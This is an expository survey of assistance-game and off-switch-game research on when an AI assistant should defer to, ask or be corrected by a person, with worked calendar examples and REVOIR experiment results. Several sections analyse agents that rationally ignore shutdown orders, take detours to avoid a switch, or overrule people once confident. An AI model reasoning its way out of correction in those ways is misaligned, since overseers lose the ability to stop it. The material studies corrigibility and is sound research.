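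Kazemipour and colleagues also bound how many steps the agent needs before it performs nearly as well as the cautious assumption allows. The bound grows in inverse proportion to the lowest probability that an observable reward appears. If a supervisor responds only one time in twenty, the guarantee allows roughly twenty times as many poor steps as with one who always responds. They show that this dependence is essentially unavoidable even in a simple bandit. In one test, an agent that already knew how the monitor behaved needed about 30 per cent fewer steps. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends the approach to environments too large for an agent to keep a separate record of every state, so it must estimate unseen rewards from similar ones.

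## What do assistance games prove about deferring to a person?

In the models of paid observation, the agent makes every choice itself and the person only judges the result. In an assistance game, the agent can also let the person choose, since she knows the objective and it does not. The best-known results on when deferring is worthwhile come from the *off-switch game* of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which they designed to study whether a machine would have a reason to let a person turn it off.

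### The off-switch game

The game has one robot, one person and one possible action, which is worth U to the person. She knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options.

| Robot's move | Payoff if she would allow the action | Payoff if she would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

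Both players receive the payoff in the table. The option to act at once covers every way of getting around her, including disabling the switch. The game also applies to milder decisions, such as whether a calendar assistant should decline a meeting itself or propose declining it.

Suppose the person is rational, which here means that she allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Proposing then yields the larger of U and 0 in every case. Without a proposal, the best the robot can do is act if the average of U is positive and switch itself off if it is negative. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference:

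Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average under the robot's belief. Δ is never negative, for the same reason that free information cannot make things worse on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem adds that Δ is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to U being above 0 and some to U being below it.

In the first calendar example, declining is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3, so Δ is 1.8. A truthful answer is also worth 1.8 for one week, because letting a rational person veto a proposal is equivalent to asking them whether to go ahead and getting a truthful answer.

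The result depends on her decision carrying information about U. If the switch were triggered at random, proposing would amount to a random choice between acting and switching off, which could never beat the better of the two.

The robot has a reason to defer however confident it is, but the reason can be very weak. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the game, in which an assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob considers all values from −40 to 60 equally likely, booking the hotel is worth 10 on average and proposing it to her is worth 18. Neth then changes the range to −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90 per cent sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and proposing 40.5.

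### A price on deference

The theorem ignores any value lost by making the proposal. If answering Rob lowers the value of Alice's trip by more than 0.5, Rob should book the hotel without telling her, even though there is a one in ten chance that she would have refused. In general, if the proposal lowers the value by c, the agent should defer only when Δ is greater than c.

A belief in the shape of a normal distribution, or bell curve, shows how quickly Δ falls as the agent learns. For a rational person and a belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

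Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area to the left of x. The table uses μ = 0.75 and the calendar's units, in which one point is worth about ten minutes of the user's time.

| σ | Chance that the action would harm her | Δ | Longest question worth asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 0.478 | 4 min 47 s |
| 1 | 23% | 0.131 | 79 s |
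| 0.5 | 7% | 0.015 | 9 s |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.0001 | under 0.1 s |

Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 makes Δ about nine times smaller. A 30-second question stops being worthwhile when σ is about 0.7, even though there is still a 14 per cent chance that she would have stopped the action. By its own estimate the assistant is right not to ask, because most of the actions she would have stopped are only slightly bad. If it gives some probability to a disaster, it should keep asking at smaller values of σ. One chance in a thousand of losing 200 points justifies a question of up to two minutes, even if the assistant is sure that the action would otherwise be good for her.

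*The Oversight Game* (2025) applies the same trade-off to longer tasks. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks, and the person chooses whether to oversee it. The model reduces to the off-switch game if the task has one step, she always oversees, and she can only give permission or shut the agent down. The agent uses its rewards to learn when asking is better than acting alone, and does not start out uncertain about her objective.

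*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) sets one penalty for the agent's request and another for the person's check. In its off-switch example, only the agent can tell a risky situation from a safe one. An agent that asks in both situations does worse than one that asks only in the risky one, because it incurs the penalty for asking more often and the person no longer learns anything from being asked, so she may stop a good proposal.

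### A person who sometimes gets it wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler a big red off switch. To cover less extreme cases, they model a *noisily rational* person, who usually picks the better option and errs more often when the options are close in value. She allows an action worth U with probability

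π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

When β is near 0 she is almost perfectly rational, and when β is very large she chooses almost at random. If the robot's belief is normal with mean μ and variance σ², their second theorem gives

Δ = σ² · E[slope of π] − |μ| · Pr(correction).

The slope of π is how much more likely she is to allow the action when it is slightly better for her. A correction here means that she decides against the robot's best guess before it acts. The term |μ| · Pr(correction) is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were independent of U. The other term is the benefit of their dependence on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

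With μ = 0.75 and σ = 1, Δ is 0.301 − 0.170 = 0.131 for a perfectly rational person, as in the table. At β = 0.5, she allows an action worth 0.75 about 82 per cent of the time, and Δ falls to 0.042, or 25 seconds of her time. At β = 1, she allows it 68 per cent of the time and Δ is −0.072. The robot then does better by acting alone, even if asking takes none of her time.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, argue that normal beliefs and this kind of noise are often unnatural assumptions. They let the robot hold any belief, and they treat a person who errs one time in ten as a rational person who, one time in ten, wants the opposite of what is good for her. This turns the game into one between two rational players who may be in conflict. In their analysis, the robot needs only five numbers:

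- the probability that the action is good for her,
- the average gain if it is good,
- the average loss if it is bad,
- the probability that she chooses correctly if it is good, and
- the probability that she chooses correctly if it is bad.

Proposing beats acting at once when the losses that she would prevent outweigh the gains that she would block by mistake:

Pr(bad) × Pr(she stops it if bad) × loss > Pr(good) × Pr(she stops it if good) × gain.

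In the calendar example, if she is equally reliable in both cases, the assistant has reason to consult her only if she is right more than 61 per cent of the time. If the assistant is 99 per cent sure that declining is good for her, she has to be right more than 98.5 per cent of the time. The more confident an agent is, the more accurate a person must be before it has reason to consult her. A robot that knows U for certain loses nothing by proposing its action to a perfectly rational person, but with anyone less reliable it should act alone.

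### When the game goes on

An agent that switches off gives up only one action in the one-round game, but when more rounds remain, it gives up everything it could have done in them.

Suppose an agent has 100 rounds and two actions. In each round, one is worth −1 to the person and the other +1, but the agent doesn't know either value. It proposes the first action, and she orders it to switch off. The agent now knows that the first action is bad, but it still gives even odds to the second being good. The expected value of staying on to propose the second action is about half of 99 points, compared with 0 for switching off. An agent that maximises her expected reward will therefore ignore the order.

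The problem is that she has only two replies, so she has to say "off" even when she means "not that one". If she can also say "wait", she can reject a proposal and keep the agent running. A rational person would say "wait" if she thought some other action was worthwhile. So when she says "off", the agent can conclude that nothing it might propose is worth doing, and it no longer has a reason to stay on.

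This repair still relies on her judgment, and a plan that covers many rounds is harder to judge than a single action. If she wrongly rejects one good plan in ten, a confident agent may have reason to overrule her. The agent can make her task easier by asking about one small step at a time, but she then spends more time answering as the number of steps grows. At one minute per question, 100 rounds would take her an hour and forty minutes.

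An agent that weighs the burden of its questions will ask about some steps and take others on its own. If deference means always giving the person the chance to stop an action beforehand, this agent is not fully deferential. It may still stop whenever she tells it to, and most people would prefer it to an assistant that asks permission to open each email. Deference is therefore better treated as a matter of degree that depends on how burdensome the questions are and how much harm the unapproved steps could do.

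### When the agent has learned all it can

In all of these games, the agent defers because it expects to learn something from her decision. Once it has learned everything it can about her objective, it has no reason left to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, called this problem *fully updated deference*. She loses little if the agent's conclusions are right, but if they are wrong, it will treat her objections as mistakes.

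Suppose the calendar assistant still expects a user who minds to complain 60 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't to complain 5 per cent of the time. But the user has muted its notifications, so she never complains, though she would still answer a direct question. Each silent week multiplies the assistant's odds that she wants the hours back by 2.375. After nine silent weeks of a fifty-week series, it puts the chance that she wants to be seen at less than one in 5,000. Even counting the possible losses in all 41 remaining weeks, it will no longer ask her a question that takes one minute of her time. If the original probability of 0.7 that she wants the hours back is still right, her answer would be worth about twelve hours.

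A designer could try to avoid this by making the agent permanently less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot serving customers whose preferences it could observe only with noise. Raising the robot's uncertainty increased its incentive to defer. However, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian calculation, and less as its uncertainty rose further. Getting the same incentive from a robot with more actions to choose from meant giving up more value.

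Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the robot in their game can learn about the objective only from the person's decision to press the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide whether to act. Likewise, a calendar assistant that could search years of the user's email might learn enough never to ask her anything. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference depends on how well calibrated the agent is and what else it can learn from. It also conjectures, without proof, that agents in practice usually have settled goals rather than uncertain ones, though it acknowledges rival conjectures.

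Another approach is to make deference independent of what the agent expects to learn. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a separate value for preserving the person's access to the switch. It proves a theorem under which the agent waits even where maximising expected reward would lead it to go ahead. It also proves that an agent can be responsive to human control without producing good outcomes, and vice versa. The paper discusses earlier work on off-switch games in which the person sees less than the agent. In these games, giving her more information can weaken the agent's incentive to wait.

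### Errors in the agent's model

In the muted-user example, the assistant's model of how people react was wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies mistakes in how the agent represents rewards. In its games, a hidden parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky route is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, which is +2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and a safe route is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates the value of the risky route as 2 + 52θ. The robot is uncertain about θ but does not know its formula may be wrong.

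A faulty robot always takes the risky route, because it expects a result of at least 2 whatever the person recommends. A faulty robot and θ = 1 occur together 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The result in every other case is at most 2, so the person loses on average whatever she does. Carey then tries several ways of adding an off switch.

- If she can order a shutdown partway along the risky route, a faulty robot ignores the order, because it still expects at least 2 from continuing.
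- If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the order, she can recommend the safe route and order a shutdown if the robot does not take it. She earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.
- If there is a detour around the place where she can order the shutdown, a faulty robot that must obey will take the detour, and the expected loss returns.
- If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, a working robot shuts down as well, and she earns nothing.
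- If the reward for shutting down equals what the robot would otherwise have expected, the result depends on the detour. The robot accepts the shutdown when the detour costs slightly more, and avoids it when the detour pays slightly more, for example because it can reuse the switch's parts.

The earlier theorems do not cover these cases because they assume that the robot's belief about θ comes from a correct model. A robot with the sign error can keep learning from the person indefinitely without discovering the error.

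One could reply that any method fails if someone implements it wrongly, and that a designer can make such errors less likely by studying people's behaviour more closely, or by giving the agent several models of how people act and letting it learn which one fits. Carey answers that reasoning over every possible world and objective is intractable, so real systems will rely on approximations, which can contain errors. He considers a proposal by Milli and colleagues, in which the robot follows the person's instructions for a fixed number of steps and then checks whether its model predicts them. He writes that a system that catches only some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has another kind.

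Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of code instead of on all of the agent's beliefs. But in his games, hard-coded obedience worked only when the agent could not avoid situations in which the person could order a shutdown, so the code would also have to stop the agent from avoiding them.

### Agents that may not value learning

Neth questions whether the agent would want the information even if its model is correct. The theorem needs Skyrms's conditions for valuing free information, which require the agent to maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Some respected theories of rational choice drop the first condition, including *risk-weighted* expected utility, which lets an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Neth points out that designers might want this caution in an AI system, and that such an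 agent sometimes prefers not to have the information.

In the calendar example, suppose a risk-weighted assistant scores a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Declining without asking scores −6 + 10 × 0.7² = −1.1 and accepting scores 0, so the assistant accepts the invitation.

Now the assistant can ask a free question that the user answers correctly 70 per cent of the time. After a "yes", its belief that she wants the hours back rises to about 0.84, and declining scores about +1.1, so it would decline. After a "no", it would accept. Before it asks, this plan has a 9 per cent chance of −6, a 42 per cent chance of 0 and a 49 per cent chance of +4. Its score is −6 + 6 × 0.91² + 4 × 0.49², or about −0.07. Never asking scores 0, so the risk of a misleading answer is enough to stop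 the cautious assistant from asking. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would ask, since the plan is worth 1.42 on average, compared with 1 for declining straight away.

It is also demanding to require that an agent be certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally hard in general, and Neth thinks a sufficiently advanced agent would recognise that its own updating could go wrong. An agent that gives any probability to such a failure will face some situation in which it should refuse free information. Neth's argument therefore removes the guarantee that such an agent will defer, but it does not show how common these situations are or whether a proposal to a user is likely to be one of them.

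Neth's other objection is more practical, because it applies even to an ideal Bayesian agent. Rob might hear Alice's "yes" as "no", or the reverse. With the belief spread from −10 to 90, a chance ε of mishearing reduces the value of proposing from 40.5 to 40.5 − 41ε. Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent, even though the question is free.

### Learning and helping at the same time

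These objections concern whether an agent will accept a person's decision, but assistance games also have an advantage that does not depend on this. In ordinary *reward learning*, the agent first collects feedback to estimate the person's objective and then acts on the estimate. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, so the agent can consider how its actions affect what it will learn and when.

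Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, they showed that an agent in an assistance game can satisfy human preferences better than one that uses standard reward learning. In the calendar example, the two approaches differ in which questions the agent asks, what it does while it waits, and how it learns from its work.

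Suppose ten unusual kinds of invitation might arrive this year, each with probability 0.1. Asking about any one kind takes 0.2 points off the assistant's score, and the answer adds 1.8 if that kind arrives. An assistant that must finish learning before it starts work would lose 2 points by asking about all ten and expect to gain only 1.8 from the answers, so it should ask nothing. An assistant that can ask later waits for an invitation to arrive, so it expects to ask one question and gain 1.6 points overall. Because it asks only about what has become relevant, it can benefit from questions that would not be worth asking in advance.

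An assistant can also make plans that depend on answers it does not have yet. Suppose the user is on a flight until noon and will present either the budget or the hiring plan that afternoon. Both need the same staffing figures, which take two hours to gather. The assistant can gather the figures during the flight and ask for her choice when she lands, whereas an assistant that had to know her choice before starting would lose the morning.

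Finally, it can choose actions that help it learn what she wants. It might accept a meeting provisionally and see whether she prepares for it, or send a rough agenda early because her edits will show what she cares about. If these steps are useful to her anyway, it gives up little to get the information. A reward learning system can also choose its questions carefully, but if it finishes collecting feedback before it acts, it cannot learn from her responses to its work.

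To do any of this, the agent has to plan over its own future beliefs, a calculation that *AssistanceZero* is meant to make feasible in larger environments. A better assistant does not become more willing to switch itself off, because its reasons for asking and deferring still disappear as it becomes certain of the objective, whether it learned the objective in a separate phase or while it worked.

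### Learning over many rounds

Most of these results describe what an agent should do if someone has already worked out the best plan. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies whether a person and an assistant can find a good plan by playing repeatedly. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then see the reward.

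*Assistance regret* measures failure as the gap between what the two players earned over all the rounds and what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. With 20 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are 10³⁰ possible pairs of policies.

Diminishing returns make the search manageable. An assistant's policy lists one response to each action the person might take, and each response helps with some of her preferences. Adding a response helps less when the list already covers most of her preferences. Existing algorithms for problems of this kind can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible result. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in these games, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

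The regret over T rounds, measured against that 63 per cent, grows at most as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of her actions stand for policies, the regret grows only as the square root of T, and halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds. She can then tell the assistant directly which policy to follow, so it doesn't have to find out by trial.

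These guarantees depend on conditions that may not hold with a real user. She has to follow an algorithm of her own and change her habits seldom enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant has to see the reward after every round, although in many tasks it can't observe the reward. Her preferences can change, but not in response to what the assistant does. The model includes no off switch and no penalty for asking questions, so it shows that the pair can learn to cooperate, but not that the assistant will defer. The work leaves open some extensions, including long interactions in which her preference stays fixed, as in the calendar example.

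### Learning in one round

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies games in which a single action by the person can show the robot what she wants. In one example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, either on top or at the side. She wants one of two shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

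Suppose the robot assumes that she acts as if she were working alone. A person who wants the first shape must place her block at the side, while one who wants the second might place it in either position. If she places it at the side, the robot's belief in the first shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). A belief of 0.25 rises only to 0.4, so the robot still favours the second shape and puts its block on top. If she places hers on top, the robot puts its own at the side. Either way it builds the second shape. She cannot prevent this when b is below 1/3, however rational the robot takes her to be.

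A robot that expects her to anticipate its response interprets the same move differently. It reasons that she knows a block on top leads to the second shape and would put one there if she wanted that shape, so a block at the side must mean she wants the first. If the robot treats her as fully rational, it becomes certain after this one move, whatever its starting belief, and builds what she wants.

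She gives up nothing by signalling, because a person who wants the second shape gets it just as easily by starting on top. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that this kind of reasoning gives the best joint plan whenever each objective has its own signal and no signal loses any value. A robot can check both conditions and find the plan in time proportional to the number of objectives times the number of actions available to each player.

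A less rational person sends a weaker signal. If the robot's starting belief in the first shape is below 1/3, then the more reliably the person expects the robot to act on its naive reading, the less she gains by signalling. Her choices must then be much more precise before the robot can trust them. The paperclip game does not meet the conditions, because the person gives up 0.02 by making one of each item to inform the robot.

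## Can acting and being corrected replace asking first?

In the block-stacking game, the person picks her first move so that the robot can work out what she wants. Most people who use an assistant instead wait until it does something wrong, then fix the mistake or complain. Such a *correction* is unprompted feedback that a person gives after the agent has acted. Unlike a question, it takes the person's time only when the assistant's guess was wrong.

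Suppose the calendar user asks for an agenda for "the planning meeting", and the assistant is 70 per cent sure she means the budget meeting rather than the hiring one. Asking her which one she means takes 2 minutes of her time. If the assistant drafts the wrong agenda, she loses 1 minute reading it and 3 minutes explaining what she meant, so drafting without asking loses her an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 minutes. A mistake takes twice as much of her time as a question, but drafting first is still better on average whenever the guess is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

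This calculation assumes that she spots the mistake. Let n be the probability that she does, k the burden of correcting it, h the harm it does before the correction arrives, and L the loss from a mistake that nobody catches. If the guess is right with probability p and the price of a question is c, the assistant should act first when

(1 − p)[n(k + h) + (1 − n)L] < c.

Suppose that if she overlooks the mistake, the wrong agenda goes out to her team and she loses 40 minutes. If she catches nine mistakes in ten, drafting first loses her an average of 0.3 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40), or about 2.3 minutes, so the assistant should ask. Drafting first is better only if she catches more than about 93 per cent of mistakes. Because L is often much larger than k + h, even a small chance of overlooking a mistake can make asking first the better choice.

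The correction must also be informative. "Wrong meeting" is enough when there are two candidates. With ten, it rules out only one, so she may have to correct the assistant several times.

### How REVOIR compares a question with a correction

REVOIR, the assistant of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, makes this comparison during a conversation. Earlier work on clarifying questions generally assumed that the conversation ends when the assistant answers, so the user can't correct it. One example in the REVOIR paper is the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The user could mean the 1947 film (Edmund Gwenn), the 1994 remake (Richard Attenborough) or the 1973 television film (Sebastian Cabot). The numbers below are invented to show the steps.

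REVOIR starts by estimating what the user might mean. A language model writes up to five possible intents in plain words and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. REVOIR rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1. The researchers prefer these scores to the probabilities a language model gives to text, because typos and sentence length can change those probabilities. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the 1947 film, 0.3 for the remake and 0.1 for the television film.

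REVOIR then estimates the value of acting. The model writes an answer based on this belief and scores it between 0 and 1 against each possible intent. An answer that names only Gwenn might score 0.9 if she means the 1947 film and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is the value of acting if the conversation ends there.

If she can reply, REVOIR adds the expected gain from a correction. For each intent, it simulates the correction she would write, updates the belief, and scores a second answer. It averages these scores, subtracts the penalty for the correction, and multiplies the result by the chance that she will need to correct the first answer. That chance is estimated as one minus the largest weight in the belief, which here is 0.4. If the second answer scores 0.9 and the penalty is 0.05, the correction adds 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34, and acting is worth 0.88.

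REVOIR estimates the value of asking by having the model propose five questions. For each one, it simulates the reply she would give under each intent, updates its belief about her intent, and works out the value of acting afterwards. It keeps the question with the highest value after penalties. Asking which version she means would reveal her intent, so the next answer would score 0.9. If the question and reply together carry a penalty of 0.1, asking is worth 0.80.

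REVOIR asks only if asking is worth more than acting. If the answer ends the conversation, asking is worth 0.80 and answering at once is worth 0.54, so it asks. If she can correct the answer, answering at once is worth 0.88 and asking is still worth 0.80, so it answers. Without any penalties, both options would be worth 0.90 when she can correct the answer, and REVOIR would act, since asking gains nothing.

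REVOIR does not account for mistakes the user overlooks. If she corrected a wrong answer only with probability n, acting in this example would be worth 0.54 + 0.34n. Asking would be worth more if n were below about 0.76, but REVOIR would still answer at once.

A language model may also write a worse answer after learning more. Good's theorem assumes that the agent can still choose anything it could have chosen before, but REVOIR writes a new answer each time, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. Suppose that rewards span a range of width D, that the assistant drafts K answers and picks the best, and that each draft has a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best possible answer. On average, the chosen answer then falls short of the best possible by at most ε + (D − ε)δ^K. If the reply to a question would improve the best possible answer by more than that,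 asking beats acting at once, before counting penalties. With D = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the required improvement is 0.24 with one draft and about 0.06 with three.

### Why removing uncertainty can mislead

Some methods choose questions by expected information gain, which is the average fall in uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, the sum of −p log₂ p over the probabilities p of all the possibilities. Entropy is 1 bit when there are two equally likely possibilities and 0 when one possibility is certain.

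Suppose an assistant is about to serve a guest tea and peanut butter toast. The guest is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and has a 2 per cent chance of a peanut allergy. Asking about the drink removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while asking about the allergy removes only 0.14 bits. But if the wrong drink loses 1 point and an allergic reaction loses 1,000, asking about the drink avoids an expected loss of 0.5 points and asking about the allergy avoids 20. An assistant that maximises information gain would still ask about the drink first.

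Information gain is a special case of the value of information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show this by replacing the reward for a good answer with the logarithm of the probability the assistant assigns to the user's true intent. The expected reward of acting is then the negative entropy of the assistant's belief about that intent. If messages carry no penalty and the user cannot correct the assistant, the value of asking minus the value of acting is exactly the expected information gain. An assistant that maximises information gain therefore acts as though its only task were to become sure of the user's intent.

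They built such an assistant, called REIGN, to isolate the effect of this choice. It uses the same language model, prompts and message penalties as REVOIR, but values a more certain belief instead of a better answer. They also tested an entropy-threshold method, which uses the same belief but ignores the penalties and keeps asking until its uncertainty falls below a fixed level.

### Ambiguous questions with and without corrections

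The researchers compared these assistants on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions with several possible meanings each. For each test, a language model played a user who had one of these meanings in mind and answered the assistant's questions. A second model scored the final answer from 0 to 1 against a reference. In one version, the first answer ended the conversation. In the other, the simulated user either accepted the answer or wrote a one-sentence correction, up to five times.

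The test came close to meeting all three conditions for replacing questions with corrections. The simulated user looked for mistakes by checking every answer against what it had meant. Short corrections carried no penalty, because a message was penalized only when it went over a word limit, with the penalty rising to 1 at twice the limit. A wrong answer had no penalty of its own, so it did no harm.

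These are REVOIR's results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model:

| Word limit (assistant / user) | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 200 / 100 | 3.95 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 3.07 | 0.56 |
| 300 / 150 | 5.18 | 0.55 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 3.63 | 0.57 |
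| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 0.55 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 | 0.56 |

When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked about half as many questions and scored slightly higher. The total number of questions and corrections also fell, except at the tightest word limit, where it rose from 1.94 to 2.24. REVOIR asked only about two questions at that limit without corrections, so it could avoid few questions, and the corrections it received outnumbered them. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were possible, so they interrupted the user more in total.

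The small model scored 0.49 when it answered without asking and 0.62 when it paraphrased the reference answer. REVOIR's best results closed a little under half of that gap without corrections and about 60 per cent with them. With corrections, REIGN's best score was slightly higher than REVOIR's, at 0.58 compared with 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, while REVOIR needed 3.6. Without corrections, REIGN asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. The entropy-threshold method scored 0.54 with corrections, after almost 12 interruptions.

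Simpler methods also got scores close to REVOIR's. With corrections, ReAct, a common technique in which a language model alternates short written reasoning with actions, scored about the same as REVOIR's best result but interrupted the user 5.1 times. Without corrections, sampling 20 ReAct responses and picking the best scored 0.56, slightly above REVOIR's best, but the model had to generate more than three times as much text. So REVOIR's main advantage with this model was fewer interruptions. When the researchers subtracted a fixed penalty for each interruption, REVOIR came out ahead once the penalty was above 0.008 without corrections or 0.002 with them.

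With the larger Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave better answers than ReAct, which rarely asked for clarification. Higher reasoning settings made GPT-5.4-mini ask even less without consistently improving its answers.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did well by covering every likely meaning of a question in one answer. When it answered directly with some reasoning, it outscored all the methods that could ask. For example, when asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed four versions and the actor in each. This makes both a clarifying question and a correction unnecessary, but the user has to read more. The scoring did not deduct points for length, so it favoured this approach.

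### Would a real person notice the mistake?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read logged conversations, imagine that they had asked the question with a given meaning in mind, and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdict matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. The researchers found that six of these 10 answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning the reader was supposed to have in mind.

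The sample is small, and the readers may have cared less about getting the right answer because they had not asked the questions themselves. Still, these six cases are the kind of error that makes it risky to rely on corrections, because a reader who accepts a plausible answer to the wrong question won't correct the assistant.

The simulated user judged whether an answer matched the intended meaning without seeing the correct answer. A user may well notice that an answer is about the wrong film, but she probably can't tell when it names the wrong actor for the right film. Corrections are therefore better at replacing questions about what she wants than at replacing checks on facts she doesn't know.

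In another test, the simulated user gave dismissive replies one time in five, such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's internal model of the user did not account for this, but it still had the best scores when the first answer ended the conversation. When corrections were possible, it came within 0.004 of REIGN's score with the small model while asking about half as many questions. The assistant can tell from a dismissive reply that it has learned little, but a mistake the user overlooks looks like approval.

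### Household tasks with hidden preferences

The second experiment had no corrections, so it tested only whether REVOIR asks well. In the ADAPT benchmark, an assistant prepares breakfast in a text simulation of a house with more than 230 objects. The simulated person has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and the score is the percentage of these preferences that the finished meal satisfies. ADAPT lets an assistant ask questions while it cooks, but REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B.

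The table shows the average score and number of questions. "New people" are simulated people whose preferences the assistant had not seen in training or in its prompt.

| Method | Score, familiar people | Score, new people | Questions, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary prompt | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO, trained to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 |
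| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, examples in its prompt | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO is a language model fine-tuned to ask questions that would help it imitate a better-informed teacher. REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than Reflection-DPO while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. The comparison on new people is fairer because, in the version with examples, REVOIR's prompt contained the true preferences of the familiar people.

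Much of the gain came from how REVOIR represented its belief. One version kept six complete profiles of what the person might want and gave each a weight. Without examples, it scored between 33 and 36 per cent, about the same as the ordinary prompt. Another version kept a separate probability for each preference, such as whether the person wants non-dairy milk, and scored between 49 and 52 per cent. Six profiles can cover few of the possible combinations of preferences, so the assistant may never consider the true one. Both versions used the same rule to compare asking with acting, which shows how much that rule depends on a good list of possibilities.

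The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so asking 20 would lower REVOIR's score by one percentage point. Yet REVOIR usually stopped after two, when it was still about 10 points short of an assistant that knew every preference. This suggests that it stopped because it expected too little gain from the next question, rather than because of the penalty.

Looking only one step ahead can cause this. Suppose a request has four equally likely meanings, each yes-or-no question can rule out half of them, a correct answer scores 1, and each question subtracts 0.3. Answering at once is right a quarter of the time, for an expected score of 0.25. Asking one question first gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20, so an assistant that looks one step ahead won't ask, even though asking two would give 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list the one-step estimate as a limitation of their method. They add that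 REVOIR cannot yet mix questions freely with actions that do not end the task, and that it still needs testing with real users.

### Movements that work as questions

In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues planned trial actions for self-driving cars, such as nudging into another driver's lane to test that person's driving style. In simulation and with human drivers, a car that did this estimated the driver's style better than one that only watched. The nudge works like a question because different kinds of drivers react differently. However, the other driver has not agreed to be tested, and on a real road she bears some of the risk before she can object. Sadigh later worked on Myers and colleagues' driving robot, which asks people questions directly.

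In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) let such behaviour emerge through training. They trained two agents together on a small grid. One played the person and knew which of two kinds of object to collect, but the other, the assistant, didn't. Both received +1 for each right object and −1 for each wrong one. The agents couldn't send messages, so the assistant could learn the task only by watching the other agent move.

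In one experiment, each agent could see only the neighbouring cells, and the agent that played the person lost 0.1 for each move. The assistant already knew the task in half of the games, but the other agent couldn't tell which ones, so it had little reason to use moves on an explanation that the assistant might not need. When the assistant didn't know the task, it learned to ask, in effect, by stepping into the other agent's view. That agent would move until it could see the object, then answer by taking one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it.

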